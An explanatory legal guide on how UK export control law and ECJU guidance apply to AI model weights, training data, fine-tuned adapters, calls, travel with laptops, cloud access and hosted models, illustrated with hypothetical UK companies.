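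Category 2 comes closer to naming biological design software. Entry 2D352 covers software that is designed for controlled DNA synthesisers and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The entry would matter to a company selling an AI design tool with its synthesiser, but not to a developer whose model only suggests sequences and has no connection with such a machine.

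The military list concerns weaponisation. It defines biological agents as pathogens or toxins "selected or modified", such as by altering their virulence or resistance to ultraviolet light, to cause casualties, degrade equipment or damage crops or the environment. A model specially trained to suggest such changes for that purpose could meet ML21, and its weights could meet ML22. The WMD end-use controls would be relevant whether or not either entry applied.

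### When does AI for drones and missiles count?

The main dual-use entry for drones, 9A012, covers unmanned aircraft designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural vision if they can fly for an hour or more. It also covers those that can fly for between 30 minutes and an hour if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of at least 46.3 km/h. A small camera drone that can fly for only 25 minutes is outside the entry, however advanced its software.

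If a drone meets the entry, the "required" test can cover one of its onboard models but not another. Suppose a company in Cardiff makes an inspection drone that flies for 90 minutes. One network detects cracks in bridges, and another steers the aircraft when the operator cannot see it. The crack detector is unrelated to the controlled characteristics. The steering network may be responsible for one of them, since controlled flight beyond the operator's vision is part of the definition. The related software entries, such as 9D001 for development, also need checking.

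Entry 9D103 covers software specially designed for modelling, simulation or design integration of missiles, certain space rockets and some of their subsystems. Annex I defines "missiles" as complete rocket systems and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Engineers increasingly train neural networks to imitate slow physics simulations so that they can test thousands of designs quickly. Such a network would fit the entry well if it were made specially for a launch vehicle. A network made for air flow in general probably would not, even if one customer builds rockets.

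Weapons and drones specially designed for military use are on the military list instead, so ML21 covers their software regardless of their range or endurance.

### How did the "500 series" controls come about?

The entries closest to the AI industry concern chips. In April 2024 the UK Government's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) added national controls on emerging technologies to Schedule 3 under the codes PL9013, PL9014 and PL9015. They covered quantum, cryogenic and semiconductor technologies, additive manufacturing equipment and advanced materials. The UK Government's *NTE 2024/04* (2024) describes them as controls that the UK and "a number of like-minded countries" had committed to implement.

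On 16 December 2025 ministers deleted all three entries and moved their contents to Annex I. The new codes have a 5 where exporters were used to seeing a digit from 0 to 4, as Berry (2025), in *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls*, points out, which is why ECJU calls them the "500 series". Of the 23 entries in ECJU's notice, 17 came from the old PL controls and six were new. These have the closest connection with AI:

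| Old entry | New entry | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| PL9013.a.4 | 3A501a16 | Advanced integrated circuits |
| PL9014.a.2 | 4A507 | Computers and related items containing advanced integrated circuits |
| PL9013.c.3 | 3D507 | Software to extract chip layout information |
| PL9013.d.2 | 3E505 | Technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors |

3A501a16 covers only chips above technical thresholds set in the legislation, so some chips that can run a model fall outside it. ECJU's notices do not reproduce these thresholds. Figures from 2024 are not reliable, because *NTE 2025/13* announced changes to the parameters of PL9013.a.4 13 months after the entry took effect. The amendments due on 1 December 2026 update the advanced computing controls again, and AEB reports that the EU has expanded its own list of integrated circuits under 3A501. The thresholds also matter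 for 4A507, because whether a server falls within that entry depends on the chips inside it.

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate, which switches the current, wraps around the channel that the current flows through. Manufacturers use this design in their most advanced chips. Entry 3E505 could cover a company's notes on producing these chips, and possibly the weights of a model that the company trained on its production data to improve the process. An older entry, 3D006, covers software specially designed for developing chips with these transistors, if it also performs certain functions such as turning a logical description into a physical layout. A general coding model that can write a chip's logical description does not meet 3D006.

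Entry 3D507 is easier for an AI system to meet. It covers software designed to reverse-engineer a chip's layout from electron microscope images. Neural networks are commonly used to recognise patterns in images, so a company with no connection to chip manufacturing could make an AI product that meets this entry.

### Does controlling a computer control the models trained on it?

An export control on a computer does not automatically extend to the computer's output. Suppose a company in Edinburgh trains a translation model on servers that fall within 4A507. It needs a licence to ship a server to Brazil, but 4A507 does not apply if it emails the finished weights there, because the weights are not a computer. The related technology controls do not apply either, because they concern information required to develop, produce or use the server, and the server works without the translation model.

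The amount of computing used to train a model doesn't affect whether it is controlled. A model trained for three months on thousands of controlled chips may be on no list, while a small network trained overnight on a laptop falls within ML21 if its developers designed it to steer a torpedo. A connection with chips can make a model controlled only if the model helps to make or operate them. If the Edinburgh company trained a second model to design chips with gate-all-around transistors, it would have to check that model against 3D006 and 3E505, wherever the training took place.

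### How does SIPRI look for specificity?

The list entries depend on purpose and function, so an exporter may not be able to classify the finished file from its contents alone. SIPRI suggests looking for indicators at each of four stages of a system's development: defining the model's goals, acquiring and preparing the data, choosing the learning method and the "classifiers" that sort inputs into categories, and training the model to optimise its weights.

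At the first stage, a contract or specification that requires the recognition of enemy tanks is good evidence of design for military use. At the second, the way data is labelled and selected can reveal the intended capability, as it did with the Bristol company's sonar recordings. The choice of categories at the third stage can reveal just as much. A classifier that sorts ships into ferries, tankers and trawlers suggests harbour management, while one that sorts them by missile armament suggests military use. By the last stage, the exporter can test whether the finished weights give a controlled item its controlled function.

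The method suits recognition models better than general language models, which do not need a fixed set of categories. For language models, the most revealing stage is often fine-tuning after the main training, but SIPRI does not treat fine-tuning separately. SIPRI also suggests using the indicators to judge whether a model enables misuse, such as human rights violations. Officials can reasonably consider this when deciding on a licence, but it should not affect whether the model is listed, because potential misuse is not a criterion in most UK list entries.

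SIPRI acknowledges that its method does not replace an ordinary assessment of the item, and that armed forces may still use off-the-shelf models that show no military purpose at any stage. It argues that controlling all such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. An exporter who is still unsure can normally use ECJU's Control List Classification Service, but ECJU announced a temporary pause in the service on 12 October 2026.

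### Is a general chatbot on the list?

A chatbot trained on a broad range of text and sold to the public is probably not on the list. Its developers did not specially design it for a listed item, and its weights are not peculiarly responsible for any controlled characteristic. Safety tests showing that it can explain missile guidance or suggest changes to a virus do not change this, because most entries do not depend on the information a model can provide.

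This conclusion is weak on two points: the wording on code-breaking software, which depends more on function, and memorisation. If a developer trained the chatbot on a manufacturer's confidential missile manuals, and it can reproduce them nearly word for word, the weights arguably contain required technology, as an encrypted copy of the manuals would. The recipient could extract the text even though nobody could identify where in the file it is stored. It is uncertain how a court would treat this, or how much of the manuals the model would have to reproduce.

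### Is a target-recognition model?

The Bristol company's sonar model is a much clearer case if the company made it for a navy. Suppose the model identifies submarines so that a torpedo can choose its target. Torpedoes are on the military list, and ML21 covers software specially designed for operating listed equipment. Even if the company had not yet chosen a weapon, ML21.d would cover the model as other software specially designed for military use. If the weights count as technology rather than software, ML22 covers them. In each case, the company needs a licence unless an exemption applies.

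Training on military sensor data is strong but not conclusive evidence that a model is specially designed for military use. A marine biologist could train a whale detector on the same naval recordings, and the detector would not be military software. The case is harder if the company designed one model from the start for both navies and port authorities, because it could argue that the model was not specially designed for military use. That argument is weaker if the model distinguishes between classes of submarine, which few port authorities need. If the company later retrains the model for a naval customer, the new version is likely to count as "modified" for military use, and the original may remain outside the list.

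### Is its labelled dataset?

It is less certain whether the company's dataset is controlled. The labelled recordings of submarines could well fall under ML22 because they give the model the ability that makes it militarily useful. "Required" technology is "only that portion" peculiarly responsible for such an ability. The background noise in the dataset is also needed for training, but it is not peculiarly responsible for recognising submarines. The company may therefore be able to send the noise abroad without a licence while keeping the submarine recordings in the UK.

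The definition of technology does not require information to be sufficient on its own, which weakens the argument that the recordings are raw material and so fall outside control. The recordings do not explain how to build a classifier, and a recipient would still need a training method, computers and skilled staff, but the same is true of many blueprints. A stronger objection is that it is hard to measure how much any one group of recordings contributed to the result, though a company holding a carefully labelled submarine collection would be unwise to rely on this. The ML17 entry for "libraries" may also apply if a sonar system uses the collection during operation.

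### What if a general model is fine-tuned to design a listed item?

Suppose a UK company fine-tunes a general protein-design model to propose enzymes that break down nerve agents, so that hospitals can decontaminate patients. The purpose is protective, but the military list includes certain enzymes of this kind, which it calls "biocatalysts". ML21 covers software specially designed or modified for the development of listed materials, and Schedule 2 defines "development" to include design and design research. The fine-tuned model is therefore a strong candidate for control, but the general model is not.

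Which file is controlled may depend on how the model was fine-tuned. Some developers change all the model's weights, which produces a complete new version. Others leave the original weights unchanged and train a small "adapter", an extra set of weights that changes the model's behaviour when the two run together. If the Oxford company uses an adapter, that small file is what enables the model to design the enzymes. The company could need a licence to send the adapter to a partner in Canada but not to send the general model, which the partner may already have.

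The uncertainty grows as the fine-tuning becomes less specific. If the company trained the model on thousands of enzymes for detergents, food and medicine, and a few of its designs happen to break down nerve agents, the test of "specially designed or modified" is hard to satisfy. If the company only types instructions into the general model, it has not modified the model. The enzyme designs the model produces could still be technology required for a listed material, so the company would have to classify them separately before sending them abroad.

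## Do emails, calls, conversations and laptops count as transfers?

If a company's weights, code or notes are on the control list, it needs a licence to email them to someone abroad or carry them out of the country on a laptop. A phone call can also need a licence. Explaining the same material in person to someone in Warsaw generally doesn't, even if the listener learns just as much, because the main prohibitions do not cover face-to-face disclosure.

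### How does the law define export and transfer?

*The Export Control Order 2008* uses "exportation" for physical removal from the UK and "transfer" for passing on software or technology in other ways. Article 2 recognises two kinds of transfer:

- "Transfer by electronic means" is transmission by fax, telephone "or other electronic media". It includes describing technology orally over the telephone.
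- "Transfer by non-electronic means" is disclosure by any other means, including speech, unless it is an export of goods.

A drive holding controlled weights counts as goods under Article 2(2), so posting it to the United States is an export rather than a transfer. ECJU treats paper in the same way, although the Order's phrase, "tangible storage media", suggests disks. In one case study in *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, a manufacturer would normally need a licence to post printed manuals for a night-vision sight to a foreign army, but doesn't need one only because the manual is already on its public website.

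The Regulation uses "export" for both physical and electronic movements, and the term includes describing technology over the telephone. Unlike the Order, the Regulation has no category for disclosure by other means.

The definitions treat the Isle of Man, which is not part of the UK, inconsistently. Taking a hard drive containing model weights there is not an export, because both instruments exclude the island from the destinations that count for physical removal. Neither makes the same exception for electronic transmission, so emailing the same weights to the island appears to need a licence. This looks like a drafting accident, but an exporter should ask ECJU before relying on that reading.

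Recent amendments do not appear to have changed these definitions. *NTE 2025/30* and the November 2026 notice that Mr. Sanctions reposted both describe changes to the Order's schedules and to Annex I.

### Which prohibitions cover which acts?

Article 3 of the Order, the ban on military items, covers exports of goods and electronic transfers. It does not mention transfer by non-electronic means.

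Article 4 has the same structure for items in Schedule 3, the UK's own dual-use list, but applies only to the destinations that the Schedule prohibits for each item. It also covers indirect routes. Brazil is a prohibited destination for the Leeds company's scanner weights, but Japan is not. If the company emails the weights to a distributor in Japan, knowing that the distributor will pass them on unchanged to Brazil, it needs a licence for that email. If the distributor is going to retrain the model first, the company could argue that retraining is "processing or working", which would take the email outside this part of Article 4.

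Two of the Order's end-use controls, Articles 6 and 12A, are also limited to exports and electronic transfers. Only three articles extend to non-electronic transfers, and all of them concern WMD purposes:

- Article 10 covers transfers within the UK.
- Article 11 covers transfers that UK persons make from abroad.
- Article 12 covers non-electronic transfers from the UK to another country.

Article 19 separately controls technical assistance, such as help with repairs or testing, and it too applies only to WMD purposes.

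The *Export Control Act 2002* gives ministers power over transfers made by speech, but they chose to extend the controls in stages. According to the Export Control Organisation's *Guidance on the transfer abroad of controlled military technology and software* (2010), the UK once controlled physical exports of military technology but not electronic ones. A company needed a licence to post a missile drawing abroad but not to fax it. The first orders under the Act closed that gap in 2004. Controls on transfers "by any means" where there was a WMD end-use also began that year, according to the Export Control Organisation's *Guidance on Export Control Legislation for academics and researchers in the UK* (2010).

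Older military guidance from the Export Control Organisation, which ran the licensing system before ECJU, is clearer on this point than the current guidance. It states that only physical and electronic transfers of controlled material need a licence, unless the exporter is aware of a WMD end-use. ECJU's technology guidance mentions the power to control transfers by any means in its opening lines. Readers could take this to mean that every conversation about a listed item needs a licence, which the articles of the Order do not support.

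### Do phone and video calls count?

Suppose the Bristol company's written recipe for training its submarine classifier is controlled technology under ML22. The recipe sets out how to clean the recordings, which training settings to use and in what order to introduce the examples. If an engineer in Bristol reads it aloud to the contractor in Warsaw on a video call, the company needs a licence, although no file has left its computers. The video call doesn't have to count as a "telephone" call, because the definition also covers other electronic media.

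Describing the technology over the telephone is enough to count as a transfer, even if the engineer isn't reading from anything. Before 27 August 2009, the Order covered telephone calls only if the technology was in a document and the caller read out the relevant part or described it closely enough to have much the same effect. An amendment replaced that test on the day the Regulation took effect, and the two instruments now have similar wording.

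ECJU's guidance still reprints the old definition as though it were current, and says that the controls on audio and video calls apply where the technology "is contained in a document". An engineer who explains an unwritten recipe from memory would be outside the controls under the guidance but within them under the Order and the Regulation. Guidance cannot narrow legislation, so a company should follow the legislation's newer, stricter wording.

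Talking about a controlled model is a transfer only if it conveys technology. ECJU gives the example of a company that makes controlled mass spectrometers and sends publicity material to a trade fair abroad. The material describes typical products and quotes satisfied customers, but it needs no licence because it contains no specific information needed to develop, produce or use the instruments. By the same reasoning, the Bristol company's sales staff could tell a customer in Oslo how many classes of submarine the model recognises. They would be more likely to need a licence if they explained how the engineers had trained it to tell two similar classes apart.

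Reading the weights of a large model aloud is impractical, but an engineer could read out those of the toy network described earlier (0.8, −1.2 and 0.3) in a few seconds. If those numbers were controlled technology, reading them over the phone would be a transfer.

It is less clear that anyone can transfer software by speaking. The Order defines software as programmes fixed in a tangible medium, and the Export Control Organisation reasoned from this in its military guidance that software is transferred only if it arrives in some tangible form. Talking a colleague through a program would not usually meet that condition, but the explanation may still be technology, to which the oral rules in both instruments apply.

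### Why is a conversation abroad different?

If the engineer flies to Warsaw and explains the recipe face to face from memory, Article 3 does not apply, because speech is not an electronic transfer and the engineer has exported no goods. The disclosure also falls outside the ordinary definition of "transfer", which covers only transfers from a person or place in the UK.

If the recipe is dual-use technology under Annex I, the result under the Regulation is the same, but for a different reason. Under Article 7, the Regulation does not apply to services or transmissions of technology that involve the "cross-border movement of persons". Annex I counts skills and working knowledge as technology, so without Article 7 it might be unclear whether the Regulation covers specialists who travel to give advice.

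Article 7 is loosely worded, but the better reading is that it exempts what travellers know and do in person, not the files they carry. A broader reading could also exempt an engineer who takes the recipe to Warsaw on a memory stick, since that too involves a person crossing a border. But that reading would let anyone avoid a licence by delivering files in person, which would largely defeat the rule that physically removing an item from the UK is an export. It also conflicts with ECJU's position on laptops. The article mentions technology but not software, which is another reason not to rely on it for a laptop full of code.

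Article 7 limits only the Regulation, so the WMD controls in Articles 11 and 19 of the Order can still apply to a conversation abroad. The Export Control Organisation's guidance for academics gives the example of a British researcher at a closed symposium in Hong Kong on predicting the next SARS outbreak. Article 11 could apply to what the researcher says there, but only if the researcher knows, or the government has said, that a delegate intends to use it for WMD purposes. UK sanctions are separate law and can restrict technical help to particular countries, so the engineer would need to check those as well.

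For listed technology with no WMD connection, some institutions go further than the legislation. The University of Liverpool's *About Export Controls* lists face-to-face activities overseas among intangible exports if staff share controlled items there, and its examples include conference presentations and meetings with collaborators. This is a sensible internal rule, because few people go to a technical meeting without any documents or files. The engineer may have slides on a laptop, or may email the details after returning to Bristol, and either would need a licence.

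The distinction is hard to justify by risk alone. A specialist could teach a foreign laboratory's staff far more in a two-week visit than in a ten-minute phone call. But requiring a licence for every technical conversation would be almost impossible to enforce, and it would interfere with the ordinary scientific communication that section 8 of the Act protects. The phone rule is also hard to enforce, since a call usually leaves no record of what the speakers said.

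The contrast is clearest in teaching, where different rules can apply to two students hearing the same lecture. The government's *Export controls on academic research* (2021) describes two postgraduates from South Asia on satellite design courses. One studies full-time in the UK, so the tutor needs a licence for face-to-face teaching only if the tutor is aware or has been informed of a WMD purpose. The other studies partly at an institution in their home country, and the tutor needs a licence to teach that student online if this involves sending controlled material that is not in the public domain.

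### What should people check before they email or share a screen?

For email, ECJU goes by the intended recipient's location, not the email address. A message to a colleague's UK account is a transfer to Singapore if the sender knows the colleague is there. ECJU expects senders to find out where the recipient is before sending controlled information. The rule covers attachments, the body of the message and images of controlled documents. The Export Control Organisation's military guidance also covers text messages and filming a document to send electronically.

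The route a transfer takes does not affect which country the licence must cover. If a company's email from Bristol to Warsaw passes through a server in a third country, the company needs a licence only for Poland, even if the server keeps a temporary copy. A similar principle applies to storing files in the cloud.

Automatic forwarding is riskier because a message can leave the country without anyone deciding to send it. In ECJU's two examples, an absent employee's email goes to a colleague overseas, and a virus scanner diverts an attachment abroad for someone to check by hand. ECJU advises companies to have mechanisms to prevent such accidents. Automatic alerts from an AI company's code repository might pose the same risk, because they can include extracts from changed files.

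Before a call or presentation, the organiser should find out whether anyone will disclose controlled technology and, if so, where each participant will be at the time. Sharing a screen can disclose technology just as speech can. A graph of a model's falling error rate probably reveals no controlled technology, but scrolling through the script that prepares the submarine recordings might reveal some. If an overseas helpdesk takes remote control of an engineer's computer, ECJU advises making sure that no controlled technology is on display unless a licence covers it.

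Even if everyone at a meeting is in Bristol, the company needs a licence if a colleague in Seoul later watches a recording that contains controlled technology. The company should take the same care with an automatic transcript sent to that colleague, since it is an email containing the technology.

Encryption does not remove the need for a licence. ECJU states this without exceptions, and the University of Cambridge's *Technology and software transfer* repeats it to researchers. Encrypted weights sent to a partner in Ohio therefore need a licence whenever unencrypted ones would. The position is less clear when the recipient has the file but no key, and so learns nothing from it. However, neither the Order nor the Regulation makes an exception for unreadable files in its definitions, and ECJU's blanket statement gives exporters no reason to assume one. Encryption is still useful for keeping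 controlled files from unintended recipients, such as a cloud provider's maintenance staff.

### Is taking a laptop abroad an export?

Taking a laptop abroad counts as an export if it holds controlled software or technology, even if the traveller shows the files to no one. Under Article 2(2), the laptop becomes military or dual-use goods because of what is stored on it, and ECJU applies the same rule to phones and memory devices. ECJU says that a licence is necessary even if the material is only for the traveller's own use. It also says that temporary transfers count, so the trip is still an export if the traveller brings the laptop back.

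This is easy to overlook in AI work because engineers often keep local copies of files they have forgotten. The Bristol employee who flies to Seoul may remember to delete the sonar recordings but forget an old version of the weights in a downloads folder. Opening the files remotely from the hotel is also a transfer, even if the laptop was empty when the employee left. An open general licence may cover routine trips if the traveller meets its conditions.

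The rule also applies to visitors, even when they are taking technology back to the country it came from. In one of ECJU's case studies, a US employee working temporarily in the UK downloads controlled technology from the American company that controls access to it. The download needs no UK licence, because the transfer is into the UK, but the employee does need one to fly back to the US with the files saved on a laptop. The same would apply to a Californian researcher who downloads controlled weights during a month in London and takes them home.

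ECJU says that visitors may need someone else to apply for the licence. It does not explain why, but the Regulation defines an exporter as a person or partnership "resident or established" in the UK, which a short-term visitor may not be. A UK company that hosts foreign engineers should therefore decide who will apply for the licence before they arrive, or give them access that leaves no files on their devices when they go home.

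### Can a foreign colleague in the UK see controlled files?

A UK company can ordinarily share controlled model weights with a foreign national in the UK without a licence, because the definitions of transfer and export do not mention citizenship and depend only on whether the recipient or destination is outside the UK. For example, a company in Bristol could email its weights to a Brazilian engineer at a flat in Bath.

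If the engineer later takes a copy to Brazil, that is an export, and according to the Export Control Organisation's military guidance, the person who takes the technology out must obtain the licence. If the engineer leaves with no files but remembers the recipe, the list-based controls do not apply, because a person's memory is not a storage medium. Describing the recipe to the Bristol office by phone from Brazil would not need a UK licence either, because the information would be coming into the UK.

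Shared accounts can turn a domestic disclosure into a transfer abroad. Suppose the engineer is visiting from a Brazilian customer and uses a company mailbox that colleagues in São Paulo also read. If the Bristol company means those colleagues to see an email it sends there, they are intended recipients and the email needs a licence. If the company only knows that they can see it, it would be unwise to argue that the transfer took place solely within the UK.

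The main exception is Article 10, which applies when the person passing on the technology is aware, or the government has said, that it is for WMD purposes and may be used abroad. According to the Export Control Organisation's guidance for academics, neither suspicion alone nor a student's nationality or subject triggers Article 10. Nationality does matter under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires certain foreign students and researchers to get clearance before working on sensitive subjects. *Export controls applying to academic research* treats this clearance as separate from export licensing, so a student who has it may still need an export licence to take controlled files home.

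### Which acts need a licence?

The table covers items on the military list or in Annex I where the exporter is in Great Britain and no exemption applies. Items in Schedule 3 fall under Article 4 of the Order instead of Article 3, and the answer for them also depends on the destination.

| Act | Provision | Covered for listed items? |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing weights, code or notes to someone abroad | Article 3(b) of the Order; Articles 2 and 3 of the Regulation | Yes, encrypted or not |
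| Describing a training recipe to someone abroad by phone or video call | Article 3(b) of the Order; Articles 2 and 3 of the Regulation | Yes, with or without a document |
| Showing controlled technology to a viewer abroad on a shared screen or in a recording | Article 3(b) of the Order; Articles 2 and 3 of the Regulation | Yes, in ECJU's view |
| Posting a drive or printed notes abroad | Articles 2(2) and 3(a) of the Order; Articles 2 and 3 of the Regulation | Yes |
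| Taking a laptop abroad with controlled files on it | Articles 2(2) and 3(a) of the Order; Articles 2 and 3 of the Regulation | Yes, even for personal use |
| Explaining a training recipe from memory, face to face, abroad | Outside Article 3 of the Order; excluded from the Regulation by Article 7 | No, unless a WMD control such as Article 11 or 19 of the Order applies |
| Showing controlled files to a foreign colleague in the UK | Outside the ordinary definitions of transfer and export | No, unless Article 10 of the Order applies |
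| A foreign colleague taking a copy of those files home | Articles 2(2) and 3(a) of the Order; Articles 2 and 3 of the Regulation | Yes |

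## Does remote access to a model or its weights count as a transfer?

If someone abroad opens a controlled file on a UK server, that is a transfer, even though the original stays where it is. Only sending prompts to a model running on the server is probably not a transfer of the model, because the user receives answers rather than software or weights. ECJU's guidance is fairly detailed on access to files, but it covers hosted software only in one short example that does not mention AI.

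### Does it matter where the server is?

ECJU's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* says that the licence depends on where the exporter and the intended recipient are, not on where the servers are. In one case study, a UK employee sends technology stored in Iceland to someone in South Africa whose server is in Thailand. The licence has to cover South Africa, whether or not the two people know where the servers are. ECJU announced this guidance in *NTE 2021/02* (2021), and the government's update history shows no later rewrite.

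A UK company can therefore store controlled files abroad without a licence if only people in the UK can open them. ECJU gives the example of a company that moves its naval gun designs to servers in another country but restricts access to employees in the UK. Cloud providers may keep copies of large files in several data centres, and an AI developer who restricts access in this way does not need a licence for each copy. For dual-use files uploaded in Northern Ireland, the people with access can generally be in the EU as well.

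ECJU applies the same approach to foreign companies. If a Canadian developer uploads weights from Toronto to a data centre in London, and its staff in Toronto later download them, ECJU does not regard the download as a licensable transfer from the UK.

The legislation is stricter if read literally. The Order covers transmission to a "person or place" outside the UK, which includes a data centre in Finland. The Regulation refers to transmission to a "destination" outside the UK, which could also mean the data centre. According to Kolja Brockmann and Lauriane Héau of SIPRI, the German licensing authority reads the EU's dual-use rules in this stricter way and considers uploading controlled software to a server outside the EU enough to require a licence.

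ECJU's interpretation fits the purpose of the controls better, because nobody abroad learns anything from a file that only people in Bristol can open. But a company that stores weights abroad without a licence is relying on that interpretation, because neither the Order nor the Regulation exempts this.

### When does access from abroad need a licence?

ECJU treats viewing a controlled file from abroad the same as downloading it, and the licence must cover every country from which someone will do either. In another case study, a company keeps cryptographic activation tokens on UK servers, and its employees use them while travelling. The company needs a licence for each country they visit. For military items, the *Open General Export Licence Access Overseas to Software and Technology* (2025) may cover an individual's own access while abroad, subject to its conditions and excluded destinations.

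A developer that shares a code repository with a partner abroad needs a licence before the partner can read anything controlled. If the whole overseas team can open a file as soon as someone saves it, ECJU requires the licence before the file is saved. If each user needs separate permission, ECJU calls it "advisable" to obtain the licence before giving permission.

AI developers also have to consider people who work on a server without needing to open the weights. For maintenance work, ECJU asks whether the access permits the person to review the controlled technology. An engineer in California who can open or copy the weights probably meets this test, while one who can only start training runs and see the error rate probably does not. The developer may have to set up that restriction, because engineers often have broad permissions on the machines they use.

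ECJU applies similar reasoning to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The company needs a licence before the test if testers abroad are likely to access and review controlled technology. This could affect a developer that hires a foreign firm to test the security of its weights, since the firm might see them if it breaks in.

### Do overseas administrators count as recipients?

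Cloud companies often have technical staff in several countries. ECJU does not require a licence just because these staff maintain the system, provided the customer has protected its files from unintended access, for example with encryption or login controls, since the staff are then not the intended recipients. If the provider's overseas staff are meant to have access to the files, the customer needs a licence.

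ECJU's rule that encrypting a file does not remove the need for a licence still applies when the file is sent to someone who is meant to read it, such as a partner in Ohio who receives encrypted weights. An administrator who replaces a faulty disk is not an intended recipient, and encryption helps to show that the company never meant the administrator to have the weights. The law firm Fieldfisher points out that UK companies have to judge for themselves which safeguards are suitable, because ECJU gives far less detail than the American regulations.

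Encryption protects stored weights better than it protects a running model. To answer a prompt, a server normally has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where an administrator with enough privileges might be able to copy them. Some processors can hide memory from the people who run the machine, but ECJU's guidance does not discuss such processors. A developer running a controlled model on foreign servers should therefore find out what the provider's staff could do while the model is running.

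Being able to give other people access can also require a licence. If someone abroad controls access to an uploaded file, ECJU treats the upload as a transfer to that person's country. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, applies this to administrators, so an administrator abroad who can grant access to controlled weights needs to be covered by a licence even if they don't plan to open them. ECJU does not give a reason, but someone who can give others access can usually give it to themselves too.

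Control over access can also change the place of export. In ECJU's example, a person in Great Britain uploads dual-use technology to an Icelandic server, and someone in Northern Ireland takes over responsibility for it. When the person in Northern Ireland grants access to someone in Singapore, the export is from Northern Ireland, not Great Britain.

ECJU says that responsibility for compliance lies "exclusively" with the owner of the technology, even if the owner has delegated the power to grant access. A cloud provider could still be responsible in some cases, because under the Regulation an exporter can be anyone established in the UK who "decides" to transmit software or technology abroad or make it available there. This will normally be the owner, but a provider that gave a foreign company access to a customer's weights without permission would seem to have made that decision itself.

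### When does "making available" begin?

For dual-use items in Annex I, the Regulation's definition of export includes "making available in an electronic form" software and technology to people outside the UK. Read literally, this means an export takes place when someone abroad becomes able to obtain the file, even if nobody sends it and they never obtain it.

Suppose a company in London gives a partner in São Paulo the login for a folder of controlled weights on Monday. The export licence arrives on Wednesday, and the partner first opens the folder on Friday. The company has complied if the export takes place when the partner opens the folder, but it has exported without a licence if the export takes place when the weights become available. ECJU's word "advisable" leaves room for treating Friday as the export date, but the Regulation's wording favours Monday. The company can avoid the problem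 by activating the login after the licence arrives.

Storing a file on a server that a hacker might break into does not by itself make the file available to people abroad. The definition of exporter also refers to someone who decides to make the item available, so it would be hard to call a theft with a stolen password the company's export. Accidental sharing is less clear, because an employee who creates a public link has decided to share the file but may have meant to share it only with colleagues in the same office.

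The Order has no equivalent phrase for military items. It uses only the word "transmission", which suggests that something has to move. If the São Paulo partner's folder held military weights, the login on Monday would probably not be a transfer, but opening the weights on Friday would be. The same applies to items on the UK's own dual-use list. ECJU does not draw this distinction in its advice, and a company would gain little from a later deadline for its military files.

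### Is using a hosted model an export?

Most customers of a hosted model receive its answers but have no access to its weights. If the model is dual-use software listed in Annex I, the Regulation's wording supports two views on whether this counts as a transfer.

One view is that the developer has made the software available to the customer. People ordinarily describe an online program as available to its users, even if they cannot download it. The Regulation mentions making software available as well as transmitting it, so the phrase must cover something more than transmission. A customer can also get much of the benefit of a controlled model without having a copy, which is a good reason to want the controls to apply.

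The other view is that the developer has supplied a service, and only the results have left the UK. The Regulation refers to making software available "in an electronic form", which suggests that the recipient must be able to obtain the software itself. The phrase would still cover files that are ready for someone to download. This view is stronger if weights count as technology, because a customer who sees only the model's answers cannot read the information in the weights.

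The second view is better, and ECJU appears to share it. In its only example of hosted software, "Company H" offers controlled design software for aircraft flight control systems as a service on its intranet. ECJU says access to use the software "would not be subject to licensing", although the data the software produces might be. Annex I has an entry for such design software, so ECJU was apparently applying the Regulation, including the phrase about making software available.

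The Company H example still gives businesses little to rely on. ECJU does not explain its reasoning or say where the users are, though its comment about accessing the results overseas suggests that some are abroad. The example is also guidance rather than law, so a court could disagree with it.

Commentators describe the UK position somewhat differently. Brockmann and Héau write that the UK looks at the location of the person accessing hosted software to decide whether there is a controlled export. This could mean that giving a customer in Brazil access is an export to Brazil. But they do not discuss Company H, and ECJU's location rule only determines where a transfer goes, not whether one has occurred. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, cites the Company H example as evidence that the UK does not treat hosted software as an export.

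The association was still asking the EU to adopt that rule four years later. DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) argues that no export occurs if users cannot download the software or access its underlying code. It bases this on whether anyone has "transmitted" the software, but does not address the words about making software available, which are the main obstacle to its argument. It also calls the EU definition of export ambiguous, which matters for exporters in Northern Ireland.

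The argument that hosted use is only a service is stronger for a military model, because the Order requires a transmission and the server transmits the model's output, not the model itself. A company in Bristol would therefore need a licence to email its torpedo software to a foreign navy, but might not need one to let the navy upload sonar recordings to a website and receive the name of each submarine. Controls on WMD assistance and sanctions might still apply, but they would not cover every such customer.

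The files of a model labelled "hosted" are sometimes sent to the user. For example, some websites download a small model to the user's browser so that it can run without sending every request to a server. The answers below assume that the weights are on the control list and that ECJU's approach to Company H is correct.

| What the customer abroad receives | Is it a transfer of the model? |
|---|---|
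| Answers from a chat website or API | No |
| Use of a version fine-tuned on the customer's data, which stays on the developer's servers | No |
| A download of the fine-tuned weights or adapter | Yes, if that file is itself controlled |
| An app that runs the weights on the customer's phone or in a browser | Yes |
| A copy in the customer's own cloud account, which the customer can open | Yes, wherever the server is |
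| A copy in that account which only the developer's UK staff can open | Probably not, but the safeguards have to work |

### Can an answer be a transfer?

A model's answer can itself be controlled technology, even when using the model needs no licence. ECJU makes this point about Company H, whose customers may need a licence for the designs they access or download abroad. The test for an answer is the same as for a document written by an employee.

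Suppose a UK company trains a model on a chip manufacturer's confidential production data. A customer in Brazil asks the model how to make a gate-all-around transistor, and it produces a correct, detailed answer. The answer could be controlled technology under 3E505, and the server has transmitted it to Brazil. A general explanation of how transistors work would not be specific enough to be controlled.

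It is less clear who has exported the answer. No employee chose to send it, and probably nobody at the company has read it. The company could argue that it decided to offer a service, not to send this particular answer. But a court might not accept that argument, because the company trained the model on the confidential data and set up a system that sends every answer automatically.

An American opinion discussed below held that a provider of computing capacity was not the exporter when its customers exported their results. That provider could not see what programs its customers were running, whereas a developer that trains and operates a model knows much more about what its answers may contain.

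The customer's own information may need different treatment. If an engineer in Brazil uploads a controlled manual and asks the model to translate it into Portuguese, ECJU's rule for files uploaded from overseas suggests that sending the translation back needs no UK licence. That reasoning is weaker if the model corrects the design or adds missing steps, because the answer then contains technology the customer did not supply.

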